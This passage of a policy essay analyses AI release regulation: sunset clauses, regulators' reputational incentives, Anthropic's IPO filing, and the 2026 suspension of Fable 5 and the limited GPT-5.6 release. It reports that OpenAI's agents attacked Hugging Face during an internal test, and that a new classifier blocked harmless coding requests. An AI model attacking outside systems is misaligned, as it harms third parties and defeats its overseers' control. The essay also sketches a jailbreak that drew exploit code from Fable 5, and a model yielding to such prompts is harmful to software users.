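The accelerated approval of drugs is an example of a permission with no end date. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, provided the company later confirms that patients benefit. It approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way and gave Biogen until 2030 to report the confirming study.

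An accelerated approval continues even if its confirming study is late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirming studies, and 35 of those studies were past their original completion dates. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. Its confirming trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not finish withdrawing the approval until 2023. The company could sell the drug throughout, so it had little reason to hurry.

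An approval that expired would reverse the incentive, because the company would lose sales if its confirming study were late. The European Union does something similar with its conditional authorisations for new medicines, which last one year and which the company has to apply to renew. But letting an authorisation lapse takes the drug away from patients who may have no alternative, so yearly renewal can become a formality. The American reform of December 2022 instead lets the FDA require the confirming study to be under way before approval, when the company most wants the agency's consent.

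The lesson applies fairly directly to AI models released before testing is finished. A regulator that approves a model on condition that the developer complete longer tests would do well to make sure those tests are under way first and to give the approval an end date.

### Expiry dates in American AI bills

Several AI laws and proposals contain expiry dates, but they differ in what expires. The table includes a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and the June 2026 draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published before introducing the FRONTIER Act.

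| Text | What expires | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A federal testing programme | Seven years after enactment | The programme ends |
| June 2026 House draft | A ban on state laws about AI development, and federal transparency and audit duties | After three years | Both end |
| FRONTIER Act | Each emergency order against a model | After 45 or 90 days | The restriction ends |
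| EU AI Act | The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act | August 2029 | The power continues for five more years |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | No date | The order stays in force |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so it is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it.

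The bill is close to what Gersen recommended for new risks. The department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing and would be updated every year. If the department used the full 90 days, the first plan would be based on at most about nine months of testing, so the updates would probably be more useful. But seven years is a long time in this field. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's best text generator was GPT-2.

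The sunset clause is also badly drafted. It ends the programme, but the ban on releasing a model without taking part is in a different section and has no end date. Under a literal reading, nobody could release a large model after seven years, because there would be no programme to join. A court would probably avoid that reading. Congress could prevent any dispute by adding a sentence that ends the ban when the programme ends.

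The House draft's three-year limit applied to a restriction on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that states could not have regulated how companies develop models during that time, but could still have regulated how people use them. The draft's own transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same schedule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress had then failed to agree on new legislation, developers would no longer have faced the federal audits, but SB 53 and the other state laws would presumably have applied to them again.

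In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015), Jason Oh modelled how temporary laws are renewed and concluded that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return if the law lapsed, and on whether key legislators find that policy acceptable. Here the permanent policy would have been state regulation. A legislator who was happy with California's rules could have let the federal law expire, while one who feared fifty different sets of rules would have conceded a lot to renew it. Both sides would have lost something if the law lapsed, so the joint expiry date gave Congress more reason to reach agreement than an expiry date for the audits alone would have.

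The draft is weak evidence that an expiry date makes agreement easier. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from another bill, and the three-year version attracted sponsors from both parties. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Opponents may have expected Congress to keep renewing the ban, or may have thought that three years without new state laws was too long.

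The sponsors later broke up the draft, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary mentions no expiry date, so this ban appears to be narrower than the draft's but permanent. That may change, because Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than its own rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). An expiry date would then matter much less, because states could pass stronger rules at any time.

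The FRONTIER Act keeps the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders short. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a fresh finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. To restrict a dangerous model for a year, the Secretary would have to issue both orders and then renew the final one three times. The short terms guard against an official who blocks a model and forgets about it. But if a new or tired Secretary let the order run out, the restrictions could end without the developer having fixed anything.

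### The European powers that renew themselves

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission amend certain parts of it without a new law, including the computation threshold for systemic risk. Article 97 grants these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. They then continue for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the first term ends. A deadlock therefore leaves the Commission's power in place, unlike the deadlock in Washington that ended Section 702.

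Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time, but rules that the Commission has already made stay in force. Article 97 limits how long the Commission can amend parts of the Act. The Commission's power to enforce the Act against a developer, including by restricting or recalling a model, is separate and has no expiry date.

Article 112 requires reviews but sets no expiry date. The Commission has to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, but the Act continues unchanged if a report is late or ignored. Parliament and the Council have until about the start of May 2029, three months before the full report is due, to object to the renewal of the Commission's powers. A shorter report on those powers is due by November 2028, so they will have some evidence, but the broadest evidence on how the Act works may come after their decision.

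### An order that a president can revoke

An executive order needs no renewal, but a president can end it in a day. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He didn't need a hearing or a vote, and he didn't have to show that the order's reporting duty had failed.

Some of the work started under the order survived, including the testing centre at NIST, which became CAISI. A few days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review their agencies' other work under the old order and drop whatever conflicted with his policy. The most important rule would have required developers to report regularly. The Commerce Department proposed it in September 2024 but had not finished it when the order was revoked.

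Companies had some warning, because the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. After the November election, a developer had little reason to spend money preparing for the Commerce Department's rule. A revocable order, like an authority with a sunset clause, can therefore lose its influence on companies before it ends. Unlike a sunset date, which is known years ahead, the end of an order depends on elections and one person's opinion.

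Trump's Order 14409 is in the same position. He could revoke it or make it stricter at any time without asking Congress, and the next president, who takes office in January 2029, could do the same. A mistake is therefore easy to correct, even when Congress is deadlocked. The NSA director, whose role in testing models rests on that order, also has much more reason to please the president than to please Congress.

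## How does fear for reputation affect the decision?

An official who approves a dangerous AI model may lose their career, while one who holds back a safe model may hear complaints only from the developer. Neither personal consequence matches what society loses from the same mistake, so an official who reads the evidence perfectly can still make a decision that the public wouldn't want.

The release rule from the opening section shows how large the gap can be. If the decider personally loses *L* from a false approval and *D* from a false hold, the rule is to approve a model when *p*, the chance that it is unsafe, satisfies

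*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Suppose a false approval costs society 20 times as much as a false hold. (The earlier example used a ratio of 99, which gave a stricter threshold.)

| Whose losses | *L* | *D* | Approves if the chance that the model is unsafe is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| An official who takes heavy blame for visible disasters | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| An official whose errors rarely come to light and who is under pressure to promote the industry | 4 | 4 | 50% |

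The official who fears blame would block a model with a 3 percent chance of being unsafe, although society would release it. The official who promotes the industry would release a model with a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, which society would hold back.

Congress has more than once required a regulator to promote the industry it regulates. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people.

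### A regulator who can wait

The simple rule allows only release or refusal, but an official can usually ask for more tests. Daniel Carpenter included this option in a mathematical model of drug approval, *Protection without Capture* (2004). Evidence about a drug's danger arrives gradually, and at each moment the regulator either approves the drug or waits. Approval puts the agency's reputation at risk and is hard to reverse. Waiting brings better information, but patients and the press grow impatient. The regulator approves once the estimated danger is low enough that more evidence isn't worth more complaints.

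Suppose an AI model has a 4 percent chance of being unsafe, releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 20, and the official's losses match society's. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. Another month of tests would catch half of all unsafe models and never raise a false alarm. If the official waits and then releases the model only if the tests find nothing, the expected loss falls to 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, plus the loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the official's loss from a month's delay is more than 0.4. If a campaign by impatient customers raises that loss to 0.5, the official releases the model at once, although nobody has learned anything new about its safety.

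Waiting would be worth much less if the official could undo an approval with little loss. Suppose testing continues after release, and withdrawing a flawed model at the end of the month limits the loss to 2 instead of 20. The expected loss from releasing now is then 0.02 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.44. Waiting makes sense only if the loss from the month's delay is less than 0.04, a tenth of the earlier figure.

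The FDA can withdraw a drug, and Carpenter (2024) calls approval reversible "at least in fact" in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But withdrawing a drug doesn't restore the agency's reputation, because it shows everyone that the agency made a mistake.

The FDA has faced both kinds of pressure. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and the episode greatly improved the agency's reputation. In the 1980s, people with AIDS made the harm caused by delay just as visible. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in less than four months in 1987, and the next year protesters surrounded its headquarters to demand that it act faster on other treatments.

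Fear of blame can also slow an approval that nobody opposes on the evidence. Henry Miller, an FDA physician who later became a critic of the agency, recalled that his team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin in 1982 after only four months. By his account, his supervisor agreed that it was safe and effective but wouldn't sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

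Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) is a statistical study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved a drug faster when the disease it treated got more press coverage, and when the richest organisation representing patients with that disease had more money. Severe diseases attract both coverage and urgent reviews, which could explain part of the pattern. But a patient group's wealth seems unlikely to make a drug safer. The studies of drug deadlines likewise suggest that outside pressure affects when officials approve drugs.

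### Fear of blame or favours to industry?

Some of the same facts would also fit a regulator that serves the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and have it run for their own benefit, which later writers call capture. Suppose the FDA approves drugs from large, familiar companies sooner than drugs from small ones, and the first drug for a disease sooner than its later rivals. Someone who believed in capture would say the FDA was favouring powerful companies and protecting those already in the market.

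Carpenter showed that a regulator with no interest in anyone's profits could still give faster approval to large companies and to the first treatments for a disease. The regulator is less certain about an unfamiliar company's application, so it has more reason to wait. Desperate patients campaign for the first treatment for a disease, while the tenth offers them little that they can't already get. Faster approval for large companies is therefore not proof of capture.

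Fear for reputation doesn't rule out capture by industry. The patient groups that press for approval often take money from the industry. Matthew McCoy and colleagues (2017) found that at least 83 percent of 104 large American patient groups received support from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Reviewers may also think about their next job. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the industry. Neither study shows that the money or the jobs changed a decision.

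In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should show that regulation moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended this and brought it about. A correlation between a company's size and its approval times can't meet that standard.

Regulatory capture and fear for reputation call for different reforms. If reviewers favour developers because they hope to work for them, a two-year ban on taking such jobs would help. The ban would not help with reviewers who fear public blame, but regular figures on the losses caused by delays might. Carpenter lists capture among the open questions about approval regulation for AI.

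### When the company chooses the moment

A regulator can judge only what companies submit, and companies choose when to submit it. Carpenter and Michael Ting studied this choice in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In their model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run further tests, submit the product or give up. If it submits the product, the regulator approves or rejects it.

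Suppose a company thinks it has a 60 percent chance of approval now and an 80 percent chance after another year of tests. Approval is worth $100 million. If the extra year costs $15 million, waiting is worth 80 − 15 = $65 million on average and submitting now is worth $60 million, so the company keeps testing. If lost sales raise the cost of the year to $30 million, it submits now. A company may apply early because it is confident or because it is in a hurry, and the regulator has to guess which.

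Carpenter and Ting predict that when testing is short, false approvals will be more common among companies that can test cheaply, usually large ones, and false holds will be more common among small companies. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. Their data on FDA approvals gave some support to the less intuitive prediction that, under certain conditions, large companies have fewer false approvals. A regulator therefore can't assume that a large company's application is either safer or riskier.

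Frontier developers have a strong reason to submit early because their products age quickly. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Another six months of testing would use up the period when a new model earns the most.

Carpenter and Ting also assumed that everyone can see every test the company runs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this isn't quite true even of drugs, since companies can see parts of their late-stage trial records that the regulator can't. It is much less true of AI, where a developer can test a model in private as often as it likes. If an unsafe model passes a test half the time, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97 percent chance of at least one pass to show the regulator. Requiring developers to register tests before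 running them, as drug companies already do for most trials, would make it harder to report only the passes.

### Would an AI reviewer fear the same mistakes?

Officials fear blame only if people can connect the harm with the decision. Doctors can look for harm from a drug by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. If a criminal plans an attack with the help of several AI models, a search engine and a textbook, nobody may ever know whether one approval made the difference. Suppose people trace only one disaster in ten back to the official in the table who fears blame. The official's expected loss from a false approval then falls from 60 to 6, and the official's threshold rises from 0.8 percent to 7.7 percent, which is laxer than society's. Some AI incidents are much easier to trace. For example, OpenAI found out within about ten days that its own agents had attacked Hugging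 Face.

When a regulator wrongly withholds approval, the mistake is more visible in AI than in medicine. Patients seldom know that a blocked drug would have helped them, but a developer whose model is on hold knows what it is losing and has the means to tell Congress, the White House and the press. An AI regulator might therefore be more lenient than the FDA, at least until a disaster occurs that everyone can trace to an approval.

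An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In the earlier example, a reviewer would wait if the loss from a month's delay were below roughly 0.04 for a model that can be withdrawn, or below roughly 0.4 for one that can't. A careful reviewer would therefore test a model for longer if the developer planned to publish its weights. Even quick withdrawal is only a partial remedy, since a cyberattack can do its damage before anyone notices.

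The federal testing centre at NIST and the UK AI Security Institute have no veto, so nobody can accuse them of approving a dangerous model, but they would look incompetent if they examined one and missed the flaw. Raising a false alarm may do them more immediate harm, because developers decide whether to let a tester see their next model. In the formula, the companies under review therefore control much of the tester's *D*.

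Secrecy weakens the incentive further. The American centre no longer publishes its findings on named models, so outsiders can't keep a record of what it caught and missed. Its reputation now depends mainly on the officials above it and the developers it tests.

### Whose anger does a developer fear?

Customers punish a developer whose product fails them, and fear of this presumably helped OpenAI decide to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was unreliable. Customers have much less reason to leave a developer because its product endangers strangers.

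Evidence from other industries suggests that this difference is large. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied companies that British financial regulators had punished. Companies that had wronged their customers or investors lost nearly nine times as much market value through damage to their reputation as they paid in fines. When the victims were third parties, the researchers found no such loss. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they incurred in legal penalties, so damage to their reputation added little or no loss. If AI companies resemble these, fear for their reputation will make their products reliable but won't do much to prevent a pandemic or an attack on the power grid.

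Staff can push a company toward caution or away from it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill humans within a decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). A company that depends on such people has reason to take safety seriously. But in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board no longer trusted Altman and had tried to restrain him, while many of the staff stood to make money from a planned share sale.

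Governments are the audience most likely to react when outsiders are harmed, but they may punish the whole industry. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a "public backlash" and "sweeping regulatory responses" even if its own models were not involved, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A shared reputation gives each company less reason to be careful. If an incident cost five leading developers $20 billion each, the developer at fault would bear only a fifth of the total.

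Fear for reputation also gives AI companies a reason to police one another, which has had mixed results in other industries. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a joint code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members then improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The code had no real penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from its reputation without following it. Nuclear operators had more success with an inspection institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It graded each plant, and other operators and the industry's insurer could see the grades.

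### Can the press make developers careful?

Journalists can tell customers which products are unsafe, and a company that expects this has a reason to spend more on safety. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues explored this idea in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), using a game between companies that create AI products and people who use them.

In a typical version, a company earns 0.4 whenever someone adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.1. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news outlets. The careful outlet judges a company correctly 90 percent of the time, but following it costs 0.1. The careless outlet is free and no better than a coin toss. Over many rounds, companies and users shift towards the strategies that have earned them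 the most.

With these payoffs, safety is worthwhile for a company only if more than 31 percent of users read the careful outlet. A safe company wins 90 percent of those readers and an unsafe one wins 10 percent, while all other users treat the two alike. Safety therefore earns a company an extra 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from each careful reader, and its cost of 0.1 is about 31 percent of that. If the careful outlet were right only 60 percent of the time, the extra would fall to 0.08, and safety wouldn't be worthwhile even if every user read it.

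In the simulations, cooperation broke down when the careful outlet was too unreliable, when following it cost more than about 0.35, or when safety cost more than about 0.25. When cooperation survived, it often rose and fell in cycles. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for news and adopted every product. Unsafe companies then took advantage of them, which made following the careful outlet worthwhile again.

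The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. The researchers tried nearly 1.2 million mixes, and 38.6 percent ended with every company making unsafe products and no user adopting any. In one pair of runs, cooperation lasted when half of the companies were safe at the start but collapsed when 45 percent were. The collapse was not permanent in a separate version with smaller populations, where players occasionally tried a strategy at random.

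Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that this game covers only harm to a product's own users. A model that helps a stranger make a pathogen may still serve its customers well, so even a customer who reads the news carefully has no selfish reason to drop it. Their real examples of successful pressure also involved visible faults that were fairly cheap to fix, whereas postponing a frontier model for six months would cost far more. Google corrected a search feature after it suggested putting glue on pizza, and OpenAI dropped contract terms that had stopped departing employees from criticising it.

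Reputation also depends on what people measure. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which incidents and news coverage reach investors and regulators as well as users. Bad coverage prompts more of a company's users to look at alternatives, and investors favour companies with high benchmark scores. But the simulated benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than users' needs justified, and late in a run they gave safety too little. A company that built its reputation on those scores would neglect safety. The researchers built this mismatch into the simulation, guided by 2023 benchmarks, and present the results as hypotheses to test.

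### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus for investors, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before first selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

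Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft IPO filing, Reuters reported. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in the public version. This is weak evidence of caution, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later lose money and sue. Long lists of risks are also common in such filings, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

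The passages on how Anthropic makes money are more informative. According to Reuters, the company told investors in the draft that its revenue depends on new models and that it can stay at the frontier only by releasing them without a break. It also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic conceded in the public version that safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. After a six-month pause, every model Anthropic sold would be at least six months old, and models that old brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in that recent quarter.

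The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing don't seem to have put investors off. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each and got $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Investors have a selfish reason to care about safety, since an incident could interrupt the company's growth. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said the immediate question was what misbehaving models meant for whether AI companies "can scale". The same article linked OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing to mounting safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first.

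Anthropic has also promised to spend heavily on computing. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the company expected in the draft to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it under agreements that it can't cancel or that require payment even if it doesn't use the computers.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancelable |
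| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Payable regardless of usage |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Payable regardless of usage |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |

Later totals are hard to compare with this one. Anthropic blacked out the overall figure in the public filing, and MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion included spending Anthropic may never have to make, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explained.

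An opinion piece in Common Dreams argued that these contracts, together with quarterly forecasts to shareholders, give Anthropic a powerful incentive not to pause, even when its own safety researchers recommend it. The piece's proposed remedy includes requiring the company to disclose whether the contracts would allow a safety pause without penalty. The exceptions CNA described cover breaches and defaults, and none mentions safety.

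The argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. Anthropic's commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $414 billion, or $41 billion a year if paid evenly over a decade. At the end of June 2026, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then raised about $79 billion before fees by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums would cover roughly five years of the payments with no revenue, leaving aside Anthropic's other costs. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model for a few months, but it could not survive losing its customers to a rival that kept releasing new models.

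New shareholders can't vote to stop a delay. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, which insulates them from market forces. A Los Angeles Times columnist complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public investors therefore have no voice in running the company. That is a drawback for investors, but it leaves the founders free to put safety ahead of quarterly results.

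They are equally free to do the opposite. thezvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the rest of the industry did too. The founders presumably own a lot of Anthropic's stock, so they would lose money if its price fell, even though they couldn't lose their jobs over it.

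## How does bargaining between governments and developers change the decision?

Anthropic's founders can overrule their shareholders, but in June 2026 they had to negotiate with a government that had just forced their newest models off the market. Officials also had something to lose, because they wanted to use some of those models to defend against cyberattacks. The safeguards agreed in such a negotiation depend partly on how dangerous the model is and partly on how much each side would lose if the talks failed.

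### An invented negotiation

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and the government wants more safeguards first. Without them, release is worth 100 to the developer and 30 to the government. If they can't agree, the model stays unreleased, the developer still earns 20 from its older products, and the government gets nothing. These fallback amounts are the two sides' *outside options*. Safeguards reduce the developer's payoff by exactly as much as they raise the government's.

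Agreement produces 130 in total and disagreement produces 20, so the two sides gain 110 by agreeing. If they share that gain equally, as in the solution John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), each gets 55 more than it would without an agreement. The developer ends up with 75 instead of 100, so it has conceded safeguards worth 25.

Now suppose the government can also restrict the older products. If the talks failed, the developer would lose 20, because it would still have to pay for staff and computers. Agreement now gains the two sides 150, or 75 each, so the developer ends up with 55. It concedes 45, although nobody has learned anything new about the model's safety.

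If the outside options are *d* for the developer and *g* for the government, and release is worth *v* to the government, the concession is

½[(100 − *d*) − (*v* − *g*)].

| Situation | *d* | *v* | *g* | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| The government threatens older products | −20 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| New tests show that the model is riskier | 20 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
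| The government threatens older products but needs the new model itself | −20 | 30 | −20 | 35 |

The concession is 35 both when tests reveal more danger and when the government makes a threat but badly needs the model. An outsider who knew only the size of the concession couldn't tell which had happened. The developer might also concede something other than safeguards, such as better terms for the armed forces, and the public would then be no safer.

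### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic had spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

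On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that, "until further notice", the company needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

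The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, but said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statutory process.

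Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The letter offered no such exemption for Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials apparently cared more about who used a model than how well its safeguards worked.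 They also had their own reason to want Mythos 5 back, since the approved organisations ran and defended critical infrastructure.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, tell officials about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

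Anthropic made a longer list of commitments. It promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for government research. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of these commitments continued existing work, so they can't all be attributed to the order.

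Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. If weaker models could already do everything in the Amazon report, the new classifier barely made the public safer and mainly inconvenienced programmers. The promise of earlier access may be worth more, since testers could use it to find a more serious flaw in a later model.

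### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, roughly the length of the window in Trump's executive order. On 26 June it released the model to only about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company submitted names and the government gave feedback.

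The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had raised concerns about GPT-5.6. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before foreign governments and criminals could use the model. OpenAI's own tests put the model below the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had found flaws in the software behind two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own.

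In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

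A few days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The government had spent weeks negotiating over which customers could use GPT-5.6, but no list of approved customers could have prevented the attack.

### Was this a licensing system?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the June executive order had created a compulsory licensing system in practice. His essay, *What Should Be Done*, opens with a disclaimer that it is neither an official nor an unofficial view of OpenAI, which implies that Ball had some role at the company. OpenAI would have gained from looser controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly called the process "a licensing system in disguise".

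Officials contradicted each other on whether developers need government approval to release a model. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A week later, a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

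| Claim | What officials or companies have put on record | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 needed permission | The 12 June letter required a licence for every foreign user | None is needed for foreign users; American users lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them |
| GPT-5.6 needed permission | OpenAI limited the release at the government's request | Officials would have issued an order if OpenAI had refused |
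| The June order punished Anthropic for an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon | Lutnick gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as his reason | Officials had a different, unstated motive |

The second inference is plausible. OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier, so nobody had to threaten it explicitly. But none of these accounts describes such a threat, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including a chance to help design the permanent rules.

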